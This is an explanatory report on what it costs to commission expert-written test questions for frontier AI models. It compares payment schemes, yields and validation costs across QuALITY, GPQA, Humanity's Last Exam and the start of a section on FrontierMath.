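# What it costs to commission expert-written questions for testing frontier AI models

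## What is paid for when experts write test questions

Scientists, mathematicians, lawyers and other professionals write test questions, usually for money, so that AI developers and independent evaluators can measure what a model can do. The questions go into a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers or marking criteria that anyone can use to score different models.

Early question sets cost little to make. MMLU, for years a standard test of language models' general knowledge, has about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources (Wolfe, *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*). By early 2025, the best models were answering more than 90% of them correctly, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). Scores that high no longer separate the frontier models (the most capable ones at a given date). Researchers call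 this saturation, and it forces them to find new questions.

A question that every frontier model gets right doesn't help rank the models, so evaluators want questions that current models get wrong. But a model can miss a question because the question is hard or because it is faulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer on file, and models solve 80% of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones. If the organisers discard every question the models solved, 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain. This filtering alone raises the error rate from 5% to 21%.

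Telling a hard question from a faulty one requires knowledge of the subject, which at the current level of difficulty usually means graduate or research training. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that more than seventy invited mathematicians contributed the unpublished problems in FrontierMath, and that only experts in the relevant subfield can solve those in its top tier. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI question set in physics, chemistry and biology, in which each research problem should take a working scientist at least three to five hours.

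Expertise makes even answering a question more expensive. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of hiring a qualified person to answer one question from various test sets. For BBQ, a test of social bias, the estimate is ten cents, based on crowdworkers who earn $15 an hour and take about 24 seconds per question. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it is $58, based on a rate of $100 an hour and about 35 minutes per question. Someone who writes a question like those in GPQA has to be able to answer it and also explain why the answer is right.

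### The stages that cost money

The first expense is recruiting experts, most of whom already have good jobs. *BigFinanceBench* (2026), a set of financial research questions, recruited investment bankers, private equity investors and equity analysts through a staffing partner and the professional networks of the company behind it and the experts already signed up. Test-makers also compete with everyone else who hires experts for AI work. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). That rate is for AI training work in general, so it is a guide to the labour market but does not show the price of a test question.

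The writer then composes the question, the answer and usually a full explanation. Long answers also need a rubric, which is a list of criteria for awarding marks. Each research problem in FrontierScience came with a rubric worth ten points, and markers had to be able to judge every criterion objectively. For *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese set of legal-practice tasks, lawyers and doctoral candidates spent about three hours on each item.

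The next step is model screening, in which the organisers run current models on the candidate question and keep it only if the models fail. The computing usually costs little compared with expert wages, but the organisers can reject a question after the writer has already done the work. In OpenAI's screening, the writer had to change an olympiad-style question if an internal model solved it. If a model scored well on a research problem, the organisers discarded the problem or had it heavily reworked. Because OpenAI screened only with its own models, Wang and colleagues expect the finished set to be biased against those models relative to competitors.

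Questions that the models answer incorrectly go to a validator, a second person who answers or reviews each question to check its answer and difficulty. Organisers' spending on this step varies widely. In FrontierScience, each olympiad-style question had at least one independent review and each research problem at least two, followed by a final review of the whole set. Questions were dropped if the writer and reviewer could not agree. Phan and colleagues had thousands of submissions and did not expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. A rule like that saves a lot of graduate-level labour but lets more errors through to publication.

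Some projects also test questions on skilled people from outside the field, who are allowed to search the web. If these non-experts still fail, that suggests looking things up is not enough. The 35 minutes in the GPQA estimate above is how long such non-experts spent on a question, so a project that sends each question to several of them may pay for more of their time than the writer's.

Revision is harder to measure. When reviewers object to a question, the writer reworks it and the reviewers check it again. *BigFinanceBench* could give only a lower bound on how much revision took place, based on its comment logs, because people often replaced earlier substantive comments with "looks good" once they had settled the matter.

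Staff time can also limit output, even when money is plentiful. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, described his own review as a limiting factor in producing a set of unsolved mathematics problems. Many mathematicians can prepare problems at the same time, but Burnham reviews every one, so hiring more writers lengthens the queue.

Spending continues after publication. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong and co-workers list faults that turn up later: ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and grading errors such as a program that rejects "4.00" when the stored answer is "4". Checking a large set by hand is very costly, so they look for statistics that flag suspicious questions and send only those to an expert.

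### Who bears the risk of a rejected question

Any of these checks can sink a question after somebody has put hours into it. The payment scheme settles who loses the money.

When experts are paid by the hour, the organisers bear the risk that a model will solve the question. An expert who spends three hours on such a question is still paid for all three. The $400 advertised for attorneys is an hourly rate. The organisers also pay more when an expert works slowly, and the expert has no financial reason to hurry.

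A flat fee per submitted question splits the risk between organisers and writers. The organisers pay even for questions they later reject, while writers earn the same for a question that takes six hours as for one that takes two. This gives writers a reason to work quickly, possibly too quickly, and leaves validators to catch any resulting mistakes.

When organisers pay by results, the writer bears the risk of rejection. The organisers usually offer a bounty, which they owe only if the question meets a stated test, such as a named model answering it incorrectly. They need to choose the test carefully, because models also fail questions that have a wrong answer key. If the bounty depends only on model failure, the organisers pay as much for those questions as for difficult ones.

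In a prize contest, the writer has to beat other writers as well. Phan and colleagues set aside $500,000 in advance, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. This caps the sponsor's prize bill however many people enter, but a writer can produce a sound question that every model gets wrong and still receive no cash. The contest softened this by offering co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question, which is a real reward for an academic and costs the sponsor almost nothing.

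### The cost of a question that survives

A fee per question says little about what a finished question set costs, because the organisers also pay for the questions that fall out along the way. The useful quantity is the cost per surviving question: total spending divided by the number of questions kept in the final set. It depends on the yield, the share of submitted questions that survive screening and validation:

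cost per surviving question = (writing pay + validation pay + screening and staff cost) ÷ yield

The three amounts in the brackets are averages per submitted question. If the yield is one in four, the organisers pay for four submissions for each usable question. Erol and colleagues calculate the expected cost of a correct answer from a model in the same way, by dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds.

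Suppose a project pays $150 for writing each submitted question, $100 for validating it, and $50 for screening and staff. At $300 per submission, 1,000 submissions cost $300,000. With a yield of 50%, the project keeps 500 questions at $600 each. If a stronger model comes out before the project closes and solves half of those 500, the yield falls to 25%. The project has still spent $300,000 but keeps only 250 questions, so the cost per question doubles to $1,200 even though the fees haven't changed.

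The doubling assumes that organisers pay for every stage on every submission. Many save money by running the cheaper test, screening, first and sending validators only the questions that pass. The cost then depends on the stage at which questions are rejected. With the same fees, if 62.5% of submissions pass screening and validators accept 80% of those, the yield is again 50%, but each surviving question costs $525 because no one validates the questions that models solved. If the screening pass rate halves, the cost rises to $925. If the validators' acceptance rate halves instead, the cost doubles to $1,050, because the organisers have already paid for every stage on the questions that validators reject.

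Suppose the organisers in the original example pay writers a bounty of $300 per accepted question instead of a flat fee of $150 per submission. Each accepted question still costs $600 in total at a 50% yield. If the yield drops to 25%, the cost rises to $900, compared with $1,200 under the flat fee. The organisers save that $300 because writers are not paid for rejected questions. If a question takes three hours to write, the writers' expected earnings fall from $50 an hour to $25, and those with better offers may leave.

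The full cost per accepted question is easiest to find where machines write the questions, because computing bills are exact. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test built on long videos, reports a total of $352.45 for 376 accepted questions, or $0.94 each, including retries and rejected candidates. *FinInteract* (2026), a set of ambiguous financial questions, also reports the yield. Each candidate passage cost $0.035 on average and about 11% led to an accepted question, so each accepted question cost $0.31. Roughly half of that was spent on passages that produced no accepted question. Expert fees are far higher, but their price per accepted question also includes rejected work.

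### What the published figures leave out

Few projects with human writers publish enough figures to fill in the formula. Salaries are the most common omission. GPQA's published budget of about $120,000, for example, excludes the pay of the researcher who led the project. Unpaid and partly paid work is also often left out. The prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam covered 550 questions, but the public set has 2,500, so most of the questions earned their writers no cash, even though they took time to write. Dividing the prize money by the number of questions gives the sponsor's prize spending per question, which is much less than the work would have cost at market rates.

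Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimated the unpublished cost of GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional work tasks, at $566,296, or about $430 a task. For each of 44 occupations, they multiplied 30 tasks by five reviews per task, 109 minutes per review and the occupation's average wage, then added up the results. The estimate leaves out writing time because OpenAI had not reported how long experts spent drafting or editing the tasks. The 109 minutes is how long people took to review a model's output, which is a different job from reviewing a new task. Wan and colleagues rate their confidence as low to medium and consider the figure a likely lower bound. In an Epoch AI podcast, one speaker guessed that OpenAI had spent millions. Both figures could be right if drafting and management cost several times as much as reviewing.

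Wages also differ by country. When Erol and colleagues redid their estimates with Indian rates, the cost of an expert answer to a GPQA question fell from $58 to between $23 and $29. *PLawBench* estimates a labour cost of over 100 RMB (about $14) per question, for about three hours of qualified legal work. At the $400 an hour American recruiters were advertising, three hours would cost $1,200.

The cost per question also depends on which questions are counted. OpenAI published 160 FrontierScience questions out of more than 700 that its experts had written and reviewed. It held the rest back to check whether a model has simply learned the public set. Because the project's budget paid for those questions too, dividing it by 160 would overstate the cost of a question more than fourfold.

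## 2021 to 2023: from crowdworker bonuses to paying PhD scientists

Researchers at New York University worked on two question sets that show how quickly prices rose in these years. QuALITY, from 2021, tests whether a model has understood a long story or article, and it cost $9.10 a question. GPQA, the graduate-level science set from 2023, cost about $220 a question. Richard Yuanzhe Pang and Samuel Bowman worked on both sets, which aim for questions that the right people can answer and everyone else gets wrong.

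### A bonus for clear and difficult questions

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, describe hiring 22 writers through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. A writer read a passage of up to 6,000 words and wrote ten multiple-choice questions about it for a flat $12.50. Each question could earn another $1.20 if it met three conditions:

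- Most of the validators who read the whole passage chose the writer's answer.
- Most of those validators also rated the question answerable and unambiguous.
- Most of five other people, who had only 45 seconds with the passage, got the question wrong.

Writers earned the $1.20 bonus only if hurried readers failed the question and careful readers agreed on the answer. If hurried readers' failure had been enough, a writer could have earned it with a vague question or a wrong answer key. Requiring only agreement among careful readers would have allowed questions as easy as the main character's name.

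On average, 4.2 of the ten questions earned the bonus, which brought a writer's pay to $17.54 per passage. A passage typically took 50 minutes, so writers earned about $21 an hour. A writer whose questions all missed the bonus would still have made $15 an hour, and one whose questions all earned it would have made about $29. Most of a typical writer's pay was therefore guaranteed, but the bonus was large enough to be worth some effort. Pang and colleagues also dropped two writers whose questions kept falling short on both clarity and difficulty.

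Screening questions with models would have been little use in 2021. The best model Pang and colleagues tested scored 55.4%, against 93.5% for people, so models failed too many questions for a writer to learn much from their failures. Writers could more easily imagine what a person in a hurry would get wrong. But the hurried readers improved, from 39.5% of questions right in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they had become better at searching the text. A question that earned the bonus early on might have missed it a few months later. Writers face a stronger version of this problem when the models used for screening improve.

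### Where the rest of the $9.10 went

Writing cost only $2.10 a question, including an allowance for Upwork's fees. The $9.10 also covers validation and the questions that Pang and colleagues later discarded. They kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions, or 88%, so writing came to about $2.40 per question kept, roughly a quarter of the $9.10. Only half of the kept questions were hard enough that most of the hurried readers got them wrong. An evaluator who wanted just those 3,360 would in effect have paid about $18 for each.

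The validators were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and much of their pay depended on accuracy. Hurried readers earned $2.25 for a batch of ten questions plus 20 cents for each correct answer, for an average of just over $17 an hour. Careful readers earned $6.50 for a passage with 20 questions, plus 50 cents for each question where both their answer and their judgment of the question's clarity matched the majority. Those bonuses averaged $8.13 per passage.

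Paying for accuracy here protects the writers. A careless reader can make a sound question look ambiguous, and a hurried reader who doesn't try can make an easy one look hard. But paying validators to agree with the majority also gave anyone who was unsure a financial reason to say "clear", because individual validators rated well over 90% of questions that way.

### Qualified people at $15 an hour

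Expertise did not always cost more. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) paid experts $15 an hour, plus bonuses when the work took longer than expected. That is less than QuALITY's writers earned, and the same rate that Erol and colleagues give for crowdworkers answering questions about social bias. The experts had formal education in their field and at least three years' work experience. About 500 of them wrote 2,177 questions in 32 fields, from anthropology to the visual arts.

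The price was low partly because Malaviya and colleagues recruited participants from 26 countries through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform whose members have already signed up for paid tasks. The work was also easier than writing a test with an answer key. Participants wrote questions that had come up in their jobs or that they were curious about, and they didn't have to know the answers. An architect, for instance, might ask what to consider before reusing the foundation of a demolished building.

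AI systems, including GPT-4 and Bing Chat, then drafted the answers. The person who had asked the question judged each claim and corrected it, which took just under 14 minutes per answer on average, or about $3.50 at the basic rate of $15 an hour. Malaviya and colleagues rechecked samples from two fields and agreed with more than 85% of most kinds of judgement, but they did not require a second professional to reach the same answer independently. The result was a set of realistic questions with one qualified person's view of the answers. This is useful for studying how professionals use AI, but it is weaker evidence that a question has exactly one right answer, which an evaluator needs to mark a model wrong.

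### How GPQA tested its questions

GPQA paid for that stronger evidence. According to Wolfe, its 61 contributors all had or were pursuing a PhD in a relevant field. A biologist, chemist or physicist wrote a four-option question from scratch and explained why the right option was right and the others wrong. Another expert in the same field answered it and suggested changes, and the writer revised it. A different expert then answered the revised version. Finally, three contributors from other fields spent at least 15 minutes trying to answer the question with unrestricted web access.

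These non-experts served the same purpose as QuALITY's hurried readers, except that they had plenty of time and lacked training in the subject. They were offered large bonuses for correct answers. Without that incentive the test would mean little, because a question looks hard if the person answering it gives up early. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that even with the bonuses they got only 34% right, when guessing alone would give 25%.

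GPQA used these test results to determine which of three nested sets each question belonged to. The last column divides its published budget of about $120,000 by the number of questions in each set.

| Set | Entry rule | Questions | Share of all questions | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | Every question collected | 546 | 100% | $220 |
| Main | At least one expert agreed with the writer, and at most two of the three non-experts were right | 448 | 82% | $268 |
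| Diamond | Both experts agreed with the writer, and at most one non-expert was right | 198 | 36% | $606 |

Diamond also admitted questions where one expert agreed and the other had made a demonstrable mistake.

The strictest set, Diamond, costs the most per question because the project paid to write and test all 546 questions and only 198 met the Diamond rule. The price of each Diamond question therefore includes the cost of nearly two others. Those others still had some value, since 250 of them are in the main set, but most evaluators use Diamond. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* calls it a standard test for frontier models, though Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* now lists it as saturated. The relevant price for an evaluator who uses only Diamond is $606 per question.

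Lucky guesses account for some of that price. With four options, at least two of three people who are guessing will answer correctly about 16% of the time, so the Diamond rule would reject about that share of sound questions that outsiders could only guess at. More options per question would reduce this waste, but writers would have to invent and explain more wrong answers.

### Two hours of expert time per question

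David Rein, who led GPQA, said that its experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. His rough breakdown of the time spent on each question is as follows, with the cost at $100 an hour:

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30 minutes | $50 |
| Two expert checks | 2 × 15 minutes | $50 |
| Three non-expert tests | 3 × 20 minutes | $100 |
| Total | 2 hours | $200 |

Multiplying $200 by 546 gives $109,200, about nine-tenths of the budget. Rein said the real figures varied slightly from stage to stage but averaged roughly this.

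Validation took three times as long as writing. The ratio was similar in QuALITY, where writing took about five minutes a question and the validators together spent between 13 and 21 minutes. With the move to PhD scientists, the balance between the two jobs stayed about the same, but hourly pay and total time per question each rose roughly five- or sixfold, which is enough to explain the jump from $9.10 to $220.

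Half of the $200 went on the non-expert tests, which show that a question is hard but provide very little evidence that its answer is correct. These tests were expensive because GPQA's "non-experts" were scientists from other fields. QuALITY could use crowdworkers at $17 an hour to show that its questions were hard, because they only had to read in a hurry, which requires no special expertise.

The breakdown allows 20 minutes for each non-expert test, but the non-experts spent more than 35. Counting the extra time, each question took about two and three-quarter hours, and $120,000 works out to around $80 an hour. Rein attributed the extra effort to the bonuses and the contributors' interest in the questions. A project that copied the design with less enthusiastic people might have to pay for the extra time.

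In Rein's breakdown, an expert in the right field needed only 15 minutes to answer a question, at a cost of $25. Erol and colleagues' estimate of $58 is higher mainly because it is based on the non-experts' time.

### How often the experts agreed

Across the full set of 546 questions, the expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. Experts make mistakes, especially on material this hard, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the question was wrong. Rein and his colleagues read all the validators' responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the validator had explicitly described making a mistake. Counting those cases, about 9% of the total, as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

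The remaining 26% is an upper limit on the share of faulty questions in the full set. Some of those disagreements were surely validators' mistakes that nobody admitted. The error rate in Diamond should be much lower because of its entry rule, but an expert can pick the writer's answer for the wrong reason, or by luck. Rein concluded that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions were sound and guessed that the true share was near the top of that range. (He also argued that a set with some errors stays useful for comparing models that score below its ceiling.)

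Later model scores support the guess. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would be hard to reach if a quarter of the answers were wrong. The score isn't conclusive, because a model may have seen the published answers during training. Rein pointed out that a model can also learn to predict the mistakes question writers often make.

A rough calculation shows why requiring two experts to agree helps so much. Suppose a fifth of the 546 questions are faulty, and an expert agrees with a faulty answer one time in four, as a guesser would. To produce the observed 65% agreement overall, experts must then agree with the sound questions 75% of the time. If each check is independent, the numbers fall like this:

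| Experts who must agree | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 437 | 109 | 20% |
| One | 328 | 27 | 8% |
| Two | 246 | 7 | 3% |
| Three | 184 | 2 | 1% |

The assumptions are crude, but the estimate is close to the real number. If non-experts get 34% of questions right, about 73% of the questions that pass two expert checks would also pass Diamond's non-expert rule. That leaves 185 questions, compared with 198 in the real set. The independence assumption is probably the weakest. A faulty answer based on a common misconception could fool every expert who sees it, and extra checks would then help less than the table suggests.

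### What another check would have cost

At 15 minutes and $100 an hour, one more expert check costs $25 a question. Checking all 546 questions again would have added $13,650, or about 11% of the budget. Checking only the 198 in Diamond would have added $4,950.

If the organisers discarded every question on which the new expert disagreed, only about 146 of the 198 Diamond questions would remain, on the assumptions above, and the cost of each would rise from $606 to about $856. The extra fees account for only $34 of that $250 increase. The rest comes from discarding questions that the project had already paid for, nearly all of which were sound.

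A cheaper way to use another expert is to ask what is wrong with the question and then fix it. GPQA allowed for this only once, after the first expert's check. Rein described a physics question that misused a technical term. One validator accepted the writer's answer and liked the question. The other pointed out the misused term and suggested a correction, but the only round of revision was over, so the wording stayed. Another check and another revision would lose very few questions. If they took 15 minutes each, they would add $50 to the price of each question, or $9,900 for the whole of Diamond.

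GPQA paid for three non-expert tests on every question, but it could have saved money by skipping them when the experts had already disagreed. In the rough calculation, about 294 questions fail to get two experts' agreement. Skipping the non-expert tests on those would have saved around $29,000 and lowered the cost of a Diamond question to about $460. But the project would have collected less data on the questions in its two larger sets, and would have lost some that entered Diamond because one expert's disagreement turned out to be a mistake.

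Rein thought that giving the experts far more time could easily raise the cost to the high six figures or even seven. At $100 an hour, a million dollars would pay for about 18 hours of work on each of the 546 questions.

### Finding the experts

Rein also found it hard to recruit people with deep expertise, because most weren't looking for extra income. Pang and colleagues had no trouble finding writers for QuALITY. They hired 22 of the 169 applicants, and spent only about $2,000 on paid trial tasks for writing and validation candidates combined.

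GPQA's $120,000 works out to about $2,000 for each of its 61 contributors, or about 20 hours' work at $100 an hour. Raising the rate to $150 would have added $60,000 to the budget but only about $1,000 to each contributor's pay, which is unlikely to persuade a busy scientist with a good salary. Rein concluded that such a project has to rely on people who want to contribute to AI evaluation for its own sake.

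GPQA's design also made recruitment harder, because each question needed three people from the same field, one to write it and two to check it. Even experts in the same subfield don't always know the same things. A lone specialist in a narrow area of chemistry could write excellent questions, but GPQA could not validate them until it found two more people who could answer them.

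## 2024: a prize contest for questions that models could not answer

In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners, and puts the cost of developing the 4,157 questions at over $200,000, or about $48 each. The conference version has 3,668 questions, which raises the figure to about $55.

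At least two experts from different organisations checked every WMDP question. GPQA spent about $100 a question on writing and two expert checks, excluding its non-expert tests. WMDP looks cheap by comparison, but "over $200,000" is a lower bound, so the true gap may be smaller.

Six months later, the same two organisations invited questions for Humanity's Last Exam from anyone with the expertise to write them, and offered prizes instead of fees.

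### Prizes, co-authorship and deadlines

Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) announced the contest on 16 September. Scale AI provided the $500,000 in prizes, half for the 50 best questions ($5,000 each) and half for the next 500 ($500 each). Judges from the two organisations could consider a question's novelty as well as its quality, and their decisions were final. Writers could not know in advance how good a question had to be to win.

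Co-authorship was more predictable than a cash prize, since one accepted question was enough. More accepted questions meant a higher place in the list of authors, so an academic who never expected to win cash still had a reason to keep submitting questions.

The organisers wanted questions from PhD students, people with more advanced academic training, or people with at least five years in a technical job. They had found that undergraduates' questions tended to be too easy for the models. Their rule of thumb was that if a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand what a question was asking, a frontier model could probably answer it.

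Writers had a little over six weeks, until 1 November, to submit questions. The organisers later moved the deadline to 15 November, according to *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru. They also accepted questions after the prize deadline, and questions sent in before the announcement could still win. The Express Tribune had reported in September that the organisers planned to collect at least 1,000 questions, and they ended up with several times that many.

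### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Writers ran the model screening themselves. sweenesm (2025), in *sweenesm's Shortform*, recalls entering a question and its answer options on the submission site, which then tried the question on several models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the exam paper, lists the models as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images.

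A question with a short exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. This allowance lets many more questions qualify. If six models all guess among five options, there is only a 26% chance that all six will be wrong, but a 66% chance that at most one will be right. However, the rule also admits questions that one of the models can actually answer.

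Writers could change a question that the models had solved and try again. The organisers encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and suggested changes such as adding more answer options. The 70,000 attempts they logged therefore probably include many versions of the same question, although Queen Mary University of London's *EECS researchers win prestigious AI benchmark competition* describes them as 70,000 submitted questions. The table shows how many were left after each filter and divides the $500,000 by that number.

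| Stage | Number | Share kept from the stage before | Prize money per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts tried on the models | 70,000 | | $7 |
| Questions that defeated the models and went to reviewers | 13,000 | 19% | $38 |
| Candidates for final approval | 6,000 | 46% | $83 |
| First release | 3,000 | 50% | $167 |
| Final public set | 2,500 | 83% | $200 |

One attempt in 28 led to a question in the final public set. The organisers also accepted questions for a private set. Counting those makes the yield somewhat higher and brings the prize money per accepted question below $200.

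Scale AI announced 3,000 questions at the first release, but its leaderboard page lists 2,700 public questions after review. In April 2025 the organisers settled on 2,500. They had removed questions in which the public had reported errors, along with questions that a model could answer by searching the web, and had replaced some of them from a backup pool.

The 13,000 questions that the models could not answer went through two rounds of human review. Scale AI recruited reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields through Outlier, its platform for expert contractors. In the first round, reviewers scored each question one to three times against a standard rubric and suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and trained reviewers approved or rejected each of the better questions.

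Phan and colleagues expected a first-round review to take three to five minutes. At that pace, the round took between 650 and 3,250 hours, depending on how many reviews each question received. Without the models' screening, reviewers would have faced all 70,000 attempts, which would have taken between 3,500 and 17,500 hours. This reduction in reviewing time is a large part of why two organisations could run an open contest.

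But screening also concentrated the mistakes. If 2% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer on file and the models failed them all, there would be 1,400 faulty questions, or 11% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. If 5% were wrong to begin with, the share would be 27%. A reviewer with five minutes could do only so much about that. (The organisers later estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.)

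sweenesm points out that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came out after the prize deadline, so few if any writers had to come up with questions that these models could not answer. The two models' scores on the finished exam are therefore not quite comparable with those of the models used to screen the questions.

### What the writers earned

Few writers earned anything close to the $200 average per question. Even if all 550 winning questions are in the final public set, 78% of the questions there earned their writers nothing, 20% earned $500 and 2% earned $5,000.

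One of the exam's top contributors had 14 questions accepted, 12 for the public set and two for the private one. Most of the contributor's questions were about computational game theory, and the others were about algebra and general relativity. The contributor won $500, the announced prize for a single question in the lower tier. That is about $36 per accepted question, without counting any time spent on rejected ones. At GPQA's rate of roughly $50 for writing a question, the 14 questions would have earned $700.

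This contributor doesn't complain about the money, and mentions another reward. The mathematician Richard Stanley is also a co-author, which gave the contributor an Erdős number of 3, meaning that three steps of joint authorship separate the contributor from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Queen Mary University of London published a notice about Marc Roth and Søren Riis, two of its researchers who were among the top 50 winners.

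Sweenesm submitted two multiple-choice questions in materials science, and the organisers accepted one. Sweenesm never found out why the other was rejected. It was about a subject where the published literature had contained false ideas that researchers later corrected, and Sweenesm chose it because models might have learned the mistakes. This is a sensible way to find questions that models get wrong, but human experts are also more likely than usual to be wrong about such subjects.

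One economist became a co-author of Humanity's Last Exam but won no cash. In *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, on Economist Writing Every Day, the economist says the $500,000 payout had seemed "incredibly generous" until Scale AI sold a 49% stake in itself.

### A contest compared with a fixed fee

A fixed fee of $200 for each accepted question would also have cost $500,000 for the final 2,500. But it would have paid equally for every question, and the total would have risen if there had been more good questions than expected.

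Under the fixed fee, the contributor with 14 acceptances would have earned $2,800, and the writer of a top-50 question would have earned $200 instead of $5,000. Someone with a sound but ordinary question would have earned more. The fee would have given writers no reward for improving a question that was already good enough to be accepted. The contest offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Those prizes should have encouraged some exceptional questions, although the incentive is weaker when writers can't tell how their questions rank.

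Prizes also made the organisers' budget safer. When they announced the contest, they could not know whether they would accept 1,000 questions or 6,000. Paying $200 for each accepted question could have cost anywhere from $200,000 to $1.2 million. A flat fee for every submission would have been too expensive. Even GPQA's $50, paid only for the 13,000 submissions that the models could not answer, would have come to $650,000.

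Phan and colleagues published the exam in January 2025, only about four months after the call, with questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries. GPQA had 61 contributors. In an open call, specialists come forward themselves, so no one has to find them. The exam covers more than a hundred subjects and includes questions about a Palmyrene tombstone inscription and how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

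Some of that breadth was possible because the contest required less proof of each answer than GPQA did. Reviewers did not have to solve a question, so the organisers could accept one from the only entrant who knew the subject. A reviewer who doesn't already know hummingbird anatomy, for example, is unlikely to confirm the number of tendons in five minutes. The organisers also allowed questions based on unpublished research.

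An open call also gives the organisers less control over the mix of subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam (about 1,025 questions), chemistry 7% and engineering 4% (about 100 questions). The organisers say they chose to emphasise mathematics, so the imbalance is partly deliberate. But a commissioner paying fees can order 300 engineering questions, while contest organisers can only offer larger prizes for a neglected subject and hope that people respond.

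The number of questions per contributor also varied widely. Texas A&M University's *Don't Panic* (2026) reports that one of the university's computer scientists, Tung Nguyen, wrote 73 of the 2,500 public questions, the second-highest total. The average across nearly 1,000 contributors was about two and a half. One prolific writer's blind spot can affect a noticeable part of a subject, but an organiser paying fees can limit this by capping the number of questions from each person.

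Writers who submit many questions but have few accepted cause a different problem. Each entry takes up the organisers' review time but only the writer's own time to produce, so it can make sense for a writer to send in many weak questions. Before release, the organisers audited a sample to find types of question that tended to be imprecise, and a low acceptance rate for the writer was one of the warning signs. They then removed or revised questions with similar problems. Paying a flat fee per submission would have made mass entry even more tempting. The weakness comes from letting anyone enter, and paying a fee to invited writers avoids it.

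The more serious objection to the contest is that it tied rewards too loosely to correct answers. A question could earn its writer a prize or co-authorship only if the models failed to answer it and it then impressed reviewers and judges. Nobody else had to arrive at the same answer, whereas QuALITY paid its bonus only when most careful readers did. Humanity's Last Exam required a detailed solution with every question, which gives reviewers something to inspect and probably deters careless writers, but guards much less against experts who are confident and mistaken.

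A fixed fee doesn't solve this by itself, because a commissioner can pay $200 for a wrong answer too. Either kind of payment should depend on an independent check. At GPQA's rate of $25 per check, having one expert check each of the 6,000 candidates would have cost $150,000, or 30% of the prize pool. The actual cost would have been higher, because these questions were harder and some of the specialists would have been difficult to find. Still, the organisers could have offered $350,000 in prizes and spent the rest on paying experts to try the questions. The smaller pool probably wouldn't have put off many people who were mainly hoping for co-authorship.

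### What the $500,000 leaves out

The prize pool did not cover the reviewing, the computing needed to screen 70,000 attempts, the students whom the organisers recruited to solve two samples of 200 questions in full before release, or the organisers' own time. The *Nature* paper lists ten people at the Center for AI Safety and more than 70 at Scale AI. After the release, a scheme paid members of the public for reporting errors, and the organisers reviewed thousands of late questions by hand for a second private set.

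The rough estimate below covers the work up to the first release. It values everyone's time at $100 an hour, as in GPQA. The amounts of time are assumptions, except for the first review round, where they come from the reviewers' instructions.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | Announced pool | $500,000 |
| First review round | 13,000 questions, one to three reviews of 3–5 minutes | $65,000–$325,000 |
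| Second review round | 6,000 candidates, 3–5 minutes each | $30,000–$50,000 |
| Audits | 400 questions, one hour each | $40,000 |
| Model screening | 70,000 attempts, four to six answers each at 10 cents | $28,000–$42,000 |
| Staff | 80 people, one week each | $320,000 |
| Total | | $983,000–$1,277,000 |

The total comes to about $390 to $510 for each of the 2,500 final questions, roughly double the $200 in prize money. The staff cost is the least certain part, because some of the people named may have spent a day on the project and others several months. Without staff costs, the range is $265 to $383, which is the fairer comparison with GPQA's $220, because that figure leaves out its lead researcher's pay. On these assumptions, the contest was no cheaper per question than hiring PhD scientists by the hour, even though most of its writers were unpaid.

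The question writers' unpaid time may be the biggest cost. If each of the 70,000 attempts took just 15 minutes, the writers spent 17,500 hours on the exam. At $100 an hour, that time would be worth $1.75 million, three and a half times what Scale AI offered in prizes.

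## Late 2024 to mid-2025: commissioning research mathematicians

Writers received no cash for most questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI paid its writers per problem for FrontierMath, a harder mathematics test it was building in the same months. It announced the test in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models solved at most 2% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

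By early 2025 FrontierMath had 300 problems in three tiers of difficulty. About 60 were at advanced undergraduate level, 120 at graduate level and 120 at research level. Epoch then added a fourth tier of 50 problems that it expected to take experts weeks.

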